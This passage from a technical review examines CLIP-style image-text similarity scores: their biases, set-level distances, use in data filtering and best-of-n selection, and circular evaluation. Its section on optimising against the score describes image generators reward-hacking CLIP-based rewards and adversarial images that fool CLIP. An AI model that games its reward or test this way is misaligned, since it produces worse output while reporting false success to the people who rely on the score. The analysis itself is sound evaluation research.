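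They suggest instead that Mistretta and colleagues' remedy helps because converting an image into one invented word keeps its main subject and discards the rest. To test this, they kept only the directions in which the embeddings of "a photo of x" vary most across the ImageNet class names. This raised average mAP from 41.6 to 49.0 for ViT-B/32, compared with 42.9 for the invented word. It helped SigLIP 2 about as much as SigLIP, by 5.8 and 5.6 points. But it lowered CLIP's mAP on finding driving scenes with the same weather or time of day, by 2.3 and 1.0 points, as expected if it removes the background instead of correcting the similarities.

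Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) show in *IsoCLIP* that no step of CLIP's training pulls two similar images towards each other. Each CLIP encoder ends with a matrix that maps its output into the shared space, W_i for images and W_t for texts. Image-text cosines depend on the product W_iᵀW_t, and image-image cosines on W_iᵀW_i. The training loss uses the first product to pull matching images and texts together, but the second appears only in a term that keeps each embedding at a fixed length.

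They then split W_iᵀW_t into directions and dropped the ones it stretches most and least, which mainly reflect one modality. Average image-to-image mAP for ViT-B/16 over 13 datasets rose from 46.3 to 52.8, compared with 49.4 for the invented word and 48.4 for skipping the final matrix. Dropping the directions made text-to-image search worse, so a scorer that compares images with both images and text would have to keep the original and the modified version.

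This gain doesn't settle the dispute, because both explanations predict it. Magistri and colleagues chose how many directions to drop using a dataset of object photographs, and most of their tests measure how well the method finds images of the same category, a kind of task where Herzog and Wang's filter also helped. Applying IsoCLIP to the weather and time-of-day tasks would better distinguish the two explanations. Herzog and Wang say their experiments don't strictly disprove the misalignment. The experiments show that the evidence offered for it has other causes, and they cover only retrieval and classification from a few examples.

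Their tables also contain results that matter more for choosing between CLIP-I and DINO similarity. With a single reference image per class, accuracy averaged over 11 datasets was 43.4% for CLIP, 57.3% for SigLIP and 59.6% for DINOv2, using encoders of the same size class. On ROxford, where the task is to find other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, mAP was 57.1 for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 91.4 for DINOv3's ViT-L/16. DINOv3 is much newer and was trained on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to CLIP's loss. Still, recognising a particular dog is more like recognising a particular building than like telling cats from dogs, which favours a recent DINO model for checking a subject's identity. The case for CLIP-I is stronger when checking whether two pictures show the same kind of thing.

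Neither score separates the subject from its surroundings. A different dog on the same sofa may score higher than the right dog on a beach, so cropping both images to the subject first is safer.

### Comparing whole sets of images

Often no real image corresponds to a particular generated one, and evaluators compare two collections instead. The Fréchet distance treats each collection's embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the centres and the spreads:

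d² = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average embeddings of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which describe how the numbers in an embedding vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For embeddings with only one number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, means of 0.3 and 0.5 with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

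FID, the best-known version, uses embeddings from Inception, an image classifier. Other versions use DINOv2 or CLIP, and CMMD compares CLIP embeddings without assuming they are normally distributed. None of these metrics uses the prompts, so shuffling the generated images among their prompts leaves the distance unchanged. A copy of the real collection gets 0, the best possible score.

*Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) proposes cFreD, a Fréchet distance that also accounts for the prompt. For each prompt, it estimates the distributions of real and generated embeddings conditioned on the prompt's text embedding, then averages the distance between them over all prompts. A realistic image that doesn't match its prompt therefore raises the distance.

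The supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, another version of the paper, compares the measures with human rankings. The HPDv2 ranking covers nine older generators and a set of real photographs, and the COCO ranking covers nine newer generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The correlations are squared, and the pair columns give the share of pairs that the measure ordered the same way as people did.

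| Measure | HPDv2, squared correlation | HPDv2, pairs | COCO, squared correlation | COCO, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.70 | 86.7% | 0.08 | 41.7% |
| Fréchet distance on DINOv2 | 0.65 | 86.7% | 0.29 | 36.1% |
| CMMD | 0.88 | 80.0% | 0.22 | 30.6% |
| CLIP score | 0.63 | 15.6% | 0.00 | 47.2% |
| cFreD | 0.97 | 91.1% | 0.33 | 66.7% |
| HPSv2, a preference model | 0.90 | 88.9% | 0.48 | 80.6% |

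Squaring a correlation removes its sign. The CLIP score's squared correlation of 0.63 on HPDv2 comes from a correlation of about −0.80, so its ranking of the entries was almost the reverse of people's. Real photographs had the lowest CLIP score, although people ranked them second.

On HPDv2, cFreD ordered only two more of the 45 pairs correctly than FID did. On a third ranking, of four generators, cFreD, FID, CMMD and the DINOv2 version all matched the human order, so that ranking can't distinguish them. cFreD has a clearer advantage on the newer generators, where the other set-level distances did worse than guessing, but it still ordered only 24 of 36 pairs correctly, against 29 for the preference model.

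The choice of encoder also affects how well the scores match human rankings. The supplement pairs 43 image encoders with 43 text encoders, and on the newer generators the correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.30. Only the DINOv2 encoders were consistently near the top. Picking the best of so many pairs after seeing the human rankings would overstate its agreement with them.

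## Testing for a preference for typical, simple or stereotyped images

An alignment score should depend only on how fully an image shows what its prompt describes. CLIPScore also varies with how familiar the subject looks, how much detail the image contains that the prompt doesn't mention, and who appears in it. Averaging over more prompts reduces random errors but not these biases, because they shift scores in the same direction each time.

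### Typical but wrong

Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether automatic scores favour typical subjects even when the image doesn't match the prompt. Its benchmark, ProtoBias, pairs a correct image of an untypical subject with an incorrect image of a typical one.

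For example, if the prompt asks for an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks, the correct image might show a platypus and two stalks, and the wrong one a dog and three stalks. Either animal fits the prompt, so the number of stalks decides which image is right. Other wrong images change the colour, size or position of a background object. A score fails a case if it rates the wrong image at least as high as the correct one.

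ProtoBias covers people, 20 pairs of animals and 18 pairs of objects, such as a bean bag and a chair. For people, "typical" means the image fits a stereotype about religion, nationality or sexual orientation. If a prompt describes a poor person with a certain number of books, the correct image might show a poor American with that many books, and the wrong image a poor Nigerian with a different number.

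A language model wrote 6,275 sets of prompts, and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell made five pairs of images for each set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model, graded how well the images matched their prompts, and Roy and colleagues kept the 62% that scored at least 8 out of 10. They tested each scoring method on 1,000 cases.

| Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 70.2% |
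| VQAScore | over 45% |
| GPT-4o as judge | over 45% |
| ProtoScore | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 24.1% |
| Human raters | 0% |

A score that couldn't detect the altered detail and had no bias towards either image would fail about half the time. CLIPScore failed 71.6% of the time, so something about the wrong images raised their scores. The likely cause is the typical subject, but the design changes the subject and the detail together. A cleaner test would compare a typical and an atypical image that are both correct.

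GPT-5's failures were mostly ties, which were common because it graded each image from 1 to 4. It never gave the wrong image the higher grade on animals and objects, and rarely did on people. If a tie counted as half a failure, its failure rate would be roughly 12%. GPT-4o made more serious errors. When it failed on animals, the wrong image scored higher by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

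Several limits of the design affect how much weight the 71.6% can bear:

- **Synthetic images.** One generator drew every picture. If it draws dogs better than platypuses, the quality of the drawing could explain part of the gap.
- **Filtering by a model.** Any mistakes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made in grading carried over into the test. Roy and colleagues also inspected the images, but the filter matters for ProtoScore too, because they built it by fine-tuning the same model.
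- **Few raters.** Five people, all with experience in machine learning, rated 300 image-text pairs one at a time. The perfect human result therefore rests on at most 150 comparisons, not on all 1,000 cases.
- **Hard pairs.** Every wrong image has a typical subject and only a subtle error. CLIPScore should fail much less often on ordinary images, where errors include missing objects.

The human ratings also cast doubt on the result for people. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters gave the correct images an average of 0.89 for animals but only 0.50 for people. A picture can't easily show that someone is uneducated or heterosexual, so many of the "correct" images of people matched their prompts poorly. The result for objects is uncertain for another reason. Roy and colleagues report that CLIPScore favoured the wrong images in all three domains, but on the 300 rated pairs, the correct images of objects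 had a higher average CLIPScore than the wrong ones, 0.60 against 0.51.

To try to fix this, they trained ProtoScore on 10,000 pairs from the same dataset, rewarding it for ranking the correct image higher by a clear margin. It takes 2.67 seconds per item, compared with 28.08 for GPT-5. The training and test pairs come from the same templates, so the 31.6% doesn't show how well ProtoScore would work on other images.

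In an ordinary evaluation, this bias would appear as low scores for prompts with unusual subjects, even when the images are correct. A generator that draws the standard version of everything could outscore one that follows the prompt. An evaluator can measure the effect by collecting correct images of typical and untypical subjects, checking them by eye, and scoring them all against the same general prompt, such as "an animal near a pond". Any consistent difference in scores between the two groups comes from the subject.

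### Detail that the prompt does not name

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP gives a richly detailed image a lower score than a plain one for the same prompt. Their argument divides the information in an image v into a part that it shares with the text t and a part that the text doesn't mention:

I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

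They then approximate the CLIP score as the shared information divided by the geometric mean of the information in the text and in the image:

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) × (I(v;t) + I(v|t)) )

Extra detail raises I(v|t), which appears only in the denominator, so the score falls. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information:

| Image | Shared with the prompt | Extra detail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
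| Sparse, one part of the prompt missing | 3 | 1 | 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75 |
| Complete, some detail | 4 | 5 | 4/√(4 × 9) ≈ 0.67 |
| Complete, rich detail | 4 | 12 | 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.50 |

The incomplete image gets the highest score. By the same formula, CLIP scores should at first rise as generators improve and their images include more of the prompt, then fall as the images fill with detail the prompt doesn't mention.

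Ba and colleagues state the approximation without deriving it from CLIP's loss. It would be exact if every fact had its own position in the embedding, with a 1 if the image or text contained the fact and a 0 if not. The dot product would then count the shared facts, and each embedding's length would be the square root of the number of facts it contained. CLIP's embeddings don't have this structure, and the formula leaves out the modality gap.

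The formula also assumes that the image embedding records the extra detail. But Ba and colleagues themselves describe CLIP's encoders as extracting minimal information, and detail missing from the embedding can't lower the cosine similarity. The penalty should therefore apply mainly to extra content that captions often name, such as added objects or a distinctive style, and much less to fine texture.

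The researchers had a language model add detail and style to 800 short prompts. Six generators drew images from both versions, and the researchers scored all the images against the short prompts. Images from the detailed prompts had lower CLIP scores for every generator, with a drop from 0.367 to 0.338 for Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.333 to 0.326 for FLUX.1-dev. Scores from an aesthetic quality predictor that ignores the prompt rose for all six.

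Another possible explanation for the drop is that the generators left out some of the requested content when given longer prompts. BLIP's matching probability also fell, by 0.03 to 0.12, although the matching head doesn't use the cosine that the formula describes. The CLIP drop was largest for the two oldest generators, which tend to follow long prompts less well. Ba and colleagues had experts check 1,000 items from their training data and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but those images came from a single recent generator.

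A second test suggests that CLIP's problem is more a failure to reward detail than a penalty for it. Each case had two older images, one of which people had preferred, and a new image that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated from the expanded prompt. CLIP ranked the new image above the preferred older one 52.8% of the time, close to chance. The test assumed the new image was better, without having people compare the two. The new image also came from a newer generator, which may have raised its score and hidden part of a penalty for detail.

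Ba and colleagues' remedy is to cap the score at a threshold θ:

capped score = min(CLIP(v, t) / θ, 1)

Every image with a cosine above the threshold θ gets the maximum score, so added detail doesn't lower the score unless it brings the cosine below θ. The capped score is used as a training target for a new model. Because the cap also makes it impossible to rank good images by this score, a second model ranks them from the image alone.

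This bias would appear as a drop in CLIPScore after a team adds automatic prompt rewriting, even though users prefer the new images. The drops in the first test are 0.7 to 2.9 points on the ×100 scale, more than the gap between the best and worst generators in Zhang and Wan's test, though the two tests used different images. The team can separate a penalty for detail from lost content by having someone check whether each image shows every item in the short prompt, then comparing scores only for pairs in which both images do.

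### Five rounds of editing

Repeated edits can raise CLIPScore while making an image worse. *Exposing Blindspots* took generated images of subjects such as weddings, houses and food, and asked five editing models to make each image show its subject in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States. The researchers repeated the instruction five times, each time editing the previous result.

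Seventeen people, each judging only their own country, saw the original beside the results of rounds one, three and five. They rated each image from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and the human rating was the average of the two. From the original to the fifth round, the mean CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2, while the human rating fell by 44.2%. The correlation between CLIPScore and the ratings was 0.42.

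The study's more detailed tables don't match these figures. They list CLIPScores close to 2 that rise by an average of only 0.7%, while human ratings fall by an average of about 41%. The size of the rise in CLIPScore is therefore uncertain, but the average CLIPScore didn't fall with the ratings in either set of figures.

The tables also show that CLIPScore can be higher for the editor whose images people rate lower. With Qwen-Image-Edit, CLIPScore rose in all six countries, by 2.0% to 5.1%, while people's ratings fell by 19% to 66%. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the ratings changed by −10.4% to +2.3%, and CLIPScore fell slightly in five countries. After five rounds, people rated Stable Diffusion's images higher in every country, but Qwen-Image-Edit's had higher CLIPScores in five of the six.

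A correlation of 0.42 is compatible with these opposite trends, because a score can partly follow ratings across different images and still rise as one image gets worse. The study found that the editors often relied on superficial signs of a country, such as flags, colour palettes and generic props. These signs plausibly increase an image's similarity to a prompt that names the country, even if a person from there finds the scene wrong.

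Half of the human rating was for image quality, which CLIPScore isn't meant to measure. An aesthetic score that ignores the prompt fell over the five rounds and correlated with the ratings at 0.78, so much of the decline probably came from visible damage. The study therefore shows that CLIPScore can miss a severe decline, but it doesn't show how much of that decline was cultural. With only two or three raters per country, individual taste affects the results.

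For an editing tool, the warning sign would be a CLIPScore that stays flat or rises with each round of editing. People who know the culture should rate the originals and the final versions, and their ratings should be reported next to the score.

### Gender in captions

CLIPScore can also depend on whether a caption fits a gender stereotype. For *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) collected 92,049 images of men and women in 88 professions, in 52 activities and with 39 kinds of object. For each image, they wrote a correct caption and one with the wrong gender, such as "a woman who is an editor" for a picture of a male editor.

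They then compared how often CLIPScore chose the correct caption for images of women and for images of men. The two accuracies differed significantly for 54.9% of the professions, activities and objects, far more than the 5% to 10% that chance would produce. CLIPScore was more accurate on images of women for makeup artists, necklaces and washing, and on images of men for miners, basketball and praying.

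A biased score can also hide improvements. A captioning model called FIBER got the person's gender wrong in 6.3% of the images, and the researchers corrected these errors with a simple rule. The average CLIPScore stayed at 66.2, and the uncorrected captions scored higher 53.7% of the time. The same kind of correction on COCO raised the reference-based metric CIDEr from 132.2 to 147.0.

Qiu and colleagues addressed this by adding CIDEr to CLIPScore. None of the professions, activities or objects then showed a significant gender difference, and the correlation with human ratings on Flickr8K-Expert rose from 51.5 to 53.8. The gender result was nearly guaranteed, because the references in the test state the correct gender in almost the same words as the correct caption. The method also needs a reference for every image. The study dates from 2023, so a newer encoder needs its own test.

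A reader can also use the swap test from the previous section on composition errors to check for this bias. This involves changing "man" to "woman", or the reverse, in captions that a person has confirmed, and counting the failures separately for each gender and occupation. If captions of male nurses fail much more often than captions of female nurses, a captioning model could raise its score by guessing gender from the job.

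### Who appears in the image

Generated images have the same problem when the prompt doesn't specify who should appear. *Bias at the End of the Score* scored sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, using CLIP, VQAScore and three preference models. The audit standardised the scores within each dataset and model, then fitted

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

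If the score were unbiased and the images perfectly matched, β₁, β₂ and β₃ would all be close to zero for the prompt "a photo of a doctor".

Gender differences in scores followed US employment statistics, with images of men scoring higher for mostly male occupations and images of women scoring higher for mostly female ones, but images of men also scored higher for many mostly female occupations. CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last among the racial groups, though its racial differences were smaller than those of HPS and ImageReward, two of the preference models. With VQAScore, images of white people ranked highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

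The images in each set also differ in small ways, such as earrings or background, so some of the gap may have other causes. Gender had less effect in a dataset whose images showed more context, such as uniforms and workplaces. The audit doesn't test a remedy.

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) made 16,000 images from 100 face photographs by changing one of 40 attributes at a time, by random amounts. They scored each image against "a photo of a face", which fits every face equally well. CLIP's score fell as makeup became heavier (a correlation of −0.33) and rose as the face looked more male (0.28). In four of the five preference models they tested, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score (0.49 to 0.68).

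Their correction estimates each face's attractiveness A with a separate model and adjusts the score S:

corrected score = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ to make the corrected score as independent of attractiveness as possible while changing the score little. They fitted these values on 1,000 images per generator and tested them on another 9,000. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and scores from HPSv3, one of the preference models, fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four preference models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after.

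Mannering and colleagues didn't apply the correction to CLIP. Adapting it to CLIP would require a reliable estimate of each trait being corrected for, such as apparent gender or makeup. Any error in that estimate would carry over into the corrected score, and the estimate could have biases of its own.

When the prompt asks for an engineer, a generator that always draws a man may get a higher average score than one that varies the person, even though both follow the prompt. A tester can check for this by taking images that people have confirmed as correct, grouping them by who appears in them, and comparing the groups' average scores for that prompt. The tester then scores the same images against an unrelated prompt, such as "a bowl of soup". If the gap between groups is the same for both prompts, it comes from the images themselves. If it appears only with the engineer prompt, the score is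 sensitive to the stereotype.

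## Using the score to filter, select or train

A score's random errors cancel when averaged over many images, but not when someone uses the score to choose between items. An image can score high because it is good or because of an error in the score, and picking the highest scores favours both kinds.

In a simple model, the score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. If the score's correlation with quality is ρ, picking the top-scoring item from a group gains, on average, a fraction ρ of the quality that picking the best item would gain. A share ρ² of the top-scoring item's lead in score comes from quality, and the rest comes from error. At ρ = 0.3, this gains 30% of the possible improvement in quality, and 91% of the lead in score comes from error.

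### Filtering training data

Dataset builders collect pictures and their captions from the web, compute the CLIP cosine similarity of each pair and discard every pair below a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) lists thresholds of 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B, on which Stable Diffusion was trained. The DataComp benchmark keeps the top 30% of its pool, which means a threshold of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with ViT-L/14.

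Filtering by CLIP score helps a great deal at first, because raw web data contains many unrelated pairs and CLIP is good at spotting them. In DataComp's pool of 128 million image-text pairs, a CLIP model trained on everything classifies 17.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly (Fang, Jose and colleagues, *Data Filtering Networks*, 2023), while one trained on the top-scoring 30% reaches 27.3% (*DataComp*, 2023). *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) calls CLIPScore a very strong baseline, which its own filter failed to beat.

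The filter removes pairs about some groups more often than others. When Hong and colleagues applied the 30% rule to 12.8 million pairs, 48% of those with English text passed. Pairs whose text contained words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed much less often than pairs with other identity words. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, a face-analysis program labelled 42% more faces male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. These labels are a program's guesses, and some groups' pictures may come from websites with poorer captions, so the audit doesn't show how much of the gap comes from CLIP's own biases. The *LAION-5B* paper (2022) warns that cosine similarity is only a heuristic and that filtering by it might worsen the biases CLIP already has.

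Some of what the filter keeps is also of little use. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) inspected 500 pairs from LAION and found that in about 21%, the only part of the image that matched the caption was written text, as on a book cover. Training on such pairs teaches a model to read text rather than recognise objects. Tightening the threshold doesn't remove them. With a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, keeping only the top half by CLIP score lowered one network's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 25.7%. When the text in each image was covered before scoring, keeping the top half raised accuracy to 32.5%.

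Go, Lee and Choi (2026), in *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, found a similar limit with about three million captioned images. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's altered captions was 57.7% after training on all the data, 58.3% on the top 70% and 57.9% on the top 50%. They ran each setting once and the differences are small, but the pattern agrees with Maini and colleagues' result. The model of quality plus error explains both results. Once a first cut removes the obvious mismatches, the remaining pairs differ less in quality, so error accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

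A stronger encoder isn't always a better filter. Fang and colleagues found that a CLIP model with about 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's could filter just as well. Clean training data mattered more, and replacing even a small part of a filter's 10 million high-quality training pairs with raw web pairs made the datasets it selected much worse. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) reports that a much stronger CLIP-style model also filtered no better than ViT-L/14.

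Recent methods change what the filter measures or how strictly it applies:

- Go and colleagues use the CLIP score only to remove the worst 30%. They then replace nouns in each remaining caption with invented words and measure how far the cosine falls. A small fall suggests that the noun contributed little to the match. With the same amount of data, choosing pairs by the average fall scored 1.00 point higher on a test of relations than choosing by similarity alone.
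- *TuringViT* (2026) also scores how well a caption stands out from other captions and other images, which should reduce the advantage of vague captions that fit almost anything.
- Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, have a CLIP model repeatedly rank its own training pool. Each time, they double the weight of the top 30% or 40% and leave everything else in, so a difficult pair that scores low early on can still rise later. In a test on 11.5 million pairs, this beat both the full pool and a subset that OpenAI's CLIP had selected.

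### Picking the best of several images

An image generator can produce different images from the same prompt, so a user can generate several and keep the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues tested this on 800 GenAI-Bench prompts. DALL-E 3 and SD-XL each generated nine images per prompt, and three people rated every image from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average rating rose over a random pick. The last row shows the largest possible gain, from choosing by the human ratings.

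| Picking by | DALL-E 3, best of 3 | DALL-E 3, best of 9 | SD-XL, best of 3 | SD-XL, best of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| PickScore | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| VQAScore | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.27 |
| Human ratings | +0.35 | +0.57 | +0.36 | +0.64 |

According to the paper, CLIPScore often left ratings the same or lower, but this is true only for DALL-E 3. Chance alone would shift an average over 800 prompts by roughly 0.014, judging by the spread in the nine images' ratings needed to produce the gains in the last row. CLIPScore therefore had no detectable effect on DALL-E 3's ratings and made a small but real improvement to SD-XL's.

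Dividing each gain by the gain in the last row gives an estimate of ρ among images for the same prompt. With nine images, CLIPScore's ρ is about 0 for DALL-E 3 and 0.11 for SD-XL, and VQAScore's is about 0.4 for both. These estimates are rough because ratings from 1 to 5 don't follow a bell curve.

Selecting images by CLIP score worked better when generators made cruder mistakes. *GLIDE* (2021) reports that people judged GLIDE, an early OpenAI generator, to match the caption better than the first DALL-E 83% of the time. When CLIP chose DALL-E's images from several candidates, GLIDE's share fell to 71%. SD-XL, the weaker generator in Li and colleagues' test, also gained more than DALL-E 3. A user can easily repeat the test by having people compare the top-scoring image with a random one from the same batch, without knowing which is which.

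### Optimising against the score

Picking the best of nine images can only find errors that occur among those nine. An optimiser changes the image, or the generator itself, to raise the score, so it can find errors that would almost never arise by chance. In *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021), optimising a picture of a dog for the text "A photo of a cat" raised the CLIP score, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single image can have a cosine of about 0.54 with the titles of ten famous artworks, while the artworks score between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles.

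The GLIDE paper reports a milder version of the problem, from a comparison of two ways to steer an image generator towards a prompt. CLIP guidance pushes each step of generation towards a higher CLIP similarity. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the prompt. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but people preferred the images from classifier-free guidance. On Elo scales, which turn pairwise votes into ratings, classifier-free guidance scored 110.9 to CLIP guidance's 29.3 for matching the caption, and 82.7 to −73.2 for realism. The paper suggests that CLIP guidance may have been exploiting the CLIP model that did the scoring.

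After training a generator on captioned images, developers increasingly fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring images. Many of the scores come from preference models built on CLIP or BLIP. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. It says that stopping training early avoids the collapse in image quality but doesn't remove the cause. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when HPSv2, which is built on CLIP, was used as the reward, the score kept rising during training, but image quality collapsed at around step 160, with badly oversaturated colours.

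Part of the cause is that the training method, GRPO, rescales the scores. It generates a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.300, 0.302 and 0.304 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would. A difference of 0.002, which may be only error, then affects the generator as much as a difference of 0.1. CLIP cosines for images of the same prompt tend to lie close together, so they should be especially prone to this problem. *Pref-GRPO* instead rewards an image for the share of pairwise comparisons it wins within its group, which made training more stable.

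Developers often combine several rewards so that one can detect problems another misses. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) describes several such systems. DanceGRPO combines CLIP with HPSv2.1, and AR-GRPO adds an image-quality model and a multimodal model that scores realism. T2I-R1 uses a preference model, an object detector, a question-answering model and a model fine-tuned to score alignment.

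One study fine-tuned the image generator Janus-Pro with different rewards to test how much combining them helps. Training on HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of composition. Training on the object detector had the opposite effect. Using both gave steadier, moderate gains, but people with duplicated limbs and distorted objects appeared under every reward. In 202 pairs of one clean and one flawed image, HPS scored the clean image higher 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Adding rewards that also miss these flaws therefore can't remove them.

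Their remedy was a multimodal model that estimates the probability that an image has no artefacts. Adding it to HPS raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. They did not test the CLIP cosine alone as a reward. A reward can also miss a violation of the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives the example of a generator trained on HPSv3 that was asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, added a person the prompt didn't mention, and still received a high score.

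A caption model can train against a CLIP reward in the same way, with the image fixed and the caption changing. Shuffling a caption's words barely affects CLIP's ability to find its image, so the reward does little to encourage grammatical sentences or correct statements of who is doing what. The reward also doesn't depend on anything after the 77th token. Adding a reward for agreement with human-written references should help, since Kasai and colleagues found that references expose false statements better than image embeddings do.

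### Circular evaluation

Before CLIP is used to score a generator, it may already have been used to filter the training data, encode the prompts, steer generation, pick the images or supply the reward. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) describes a generator that works from CLIP embeddings, and its developers chose the settings for generating images with a CLIP-based predictor of human judgements.

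A high CLIP score is weaker evidence the more directly CLIP was involved in producing the final image. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (2021) measured this effect on 3D objects optimised to match captions. The table shows how often the encoder used for grading picked the right caption out of 153 for a rendered view. LiT is a CLIP-type model trained on a different, larger dataset.

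| Encoder used for optimising | Graded by CLIP ViT-B/32 | Graded by CLIP ViT-B/16 | Graded by LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | 77.1% | 79.1% | 75.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.6% | 74.2% | 42.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.8% | 93.5% | 35.6% |
| LiT | 59.5% | 66.7% | 88.9% |

The objects scored higher than real photographs under the encoder that guided them, but lower under any other encoder. The row for photographs shows that LiT can recognise the captions, so the 42.8% isn't explained by LiT being a weak grader. Objects optimised with ViT-B/32 scored much higher under the second CLIP model than under LiT, probably because both CLIP models learned from the same data and share some errors.

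*DreamFusion* (2022), which used an image generator instead of CLIP to guide its 3D objects, says that methods trained with CLIP have an "unfair advantage" under a CLIP metric. Its reimplementation of Dream Fields scored 99.9% under the CLIP model used for optimising and 78.6% under a second CLIP model. With the colours removed to leave only the shape, its score under the second model fell to 1.3%, close to guessing. Under that same model, DreamFusion's own objects scored 75.1% in colour and 42.5% on shape. Someone who needed a usable 3D shape would have chosen the wrong method from the colour scores alone.

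To check for circularity, an evaluator should first list every stage that used CLIP or a model built on it, then choose a second encoder that was not used at any stage and was trained on different data. This rules out other OpenAI checkpoints. OpenCLIP models trained on LAION are only partly independent, because OpenAI's CLIP filtered that data. The evaluator should then use both encoders to score the system's output, the output of the same system without the CLIP-based step, and real photographs that match the prompts. If the CLIP-based step gives a clear gain under the first encoder but little or none under the second, the gain probably comes from the first encoder's errors. A gain under both is stronger evidence, but two encoders can share a weakness, such as confusing which object has which colour, so people should still compare a sample of images made with and without the step.

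## Choosing and validating another measure

Among the alternatives to CLIP and BLIP similarity, VQAScore, question-splitting methods and judge models process the image and the text together instead of comparing two finished embeddings. Preference models learn from people's choices between images. Each of these measures has its own drawbacks and failures, so evaluators need to check it on their own prompts and images before using it.

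### VQAScore: one yes-or-no question

VQAScore turns the prompt into a question for a visual question-answering model. For the prompt "The moon is over the cow", the model receives the image and the question 'Does this figure show "The moon is over the cow"?', with an instruction to answer yes or no. It assigns a probability to every token that could begin its answer, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

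VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question made from the text)

The score is the probability of "Yes", so if "Yes" has a probability of 0.85 and "No" 0.13, the score is 0.85. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* introduces CLIP-FlanT5, a model built for this score. CLIP encodes the image and the text separately, but CLIP-FlanT5 lets the image and the question influence each other, so the word "over" can affect which parts of the picture count. CLIP-FlanT5 contains a CLIP image encoder, so it isn't a fully independent check on CLIP.

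VQAScore depends heavily on the model that answers its questions. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared alignment measures against human ratings from GenAI-Bench. VQAScore's Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.553 using CLIP-FlanT5 and 0.698 using Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 0.168 for CLIPScore and 0.273 for BLIP-2. The newer Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.659. Because results vary this much, and newer models aren't always better, a report has to name the exact model.

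VQAScores tend to cluster near 1. Stable Diffusion 3, a generator from 2024, averaged about 0.91 in Zhang and Wan's test, and better generators have even less room to improve. The average then depends mostly on a few failures. An image that scores 0.20 instead of 0.99 lowers it as much as 79 images that score 0.98 instead of 0.99. Reporting the share of images below a fixed score, such as 0.5, shows how common those failures are. VQAScore doesn't show which detail was wrong or measure how good the image looks.

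### TIFA and DSG: splitting the prompt

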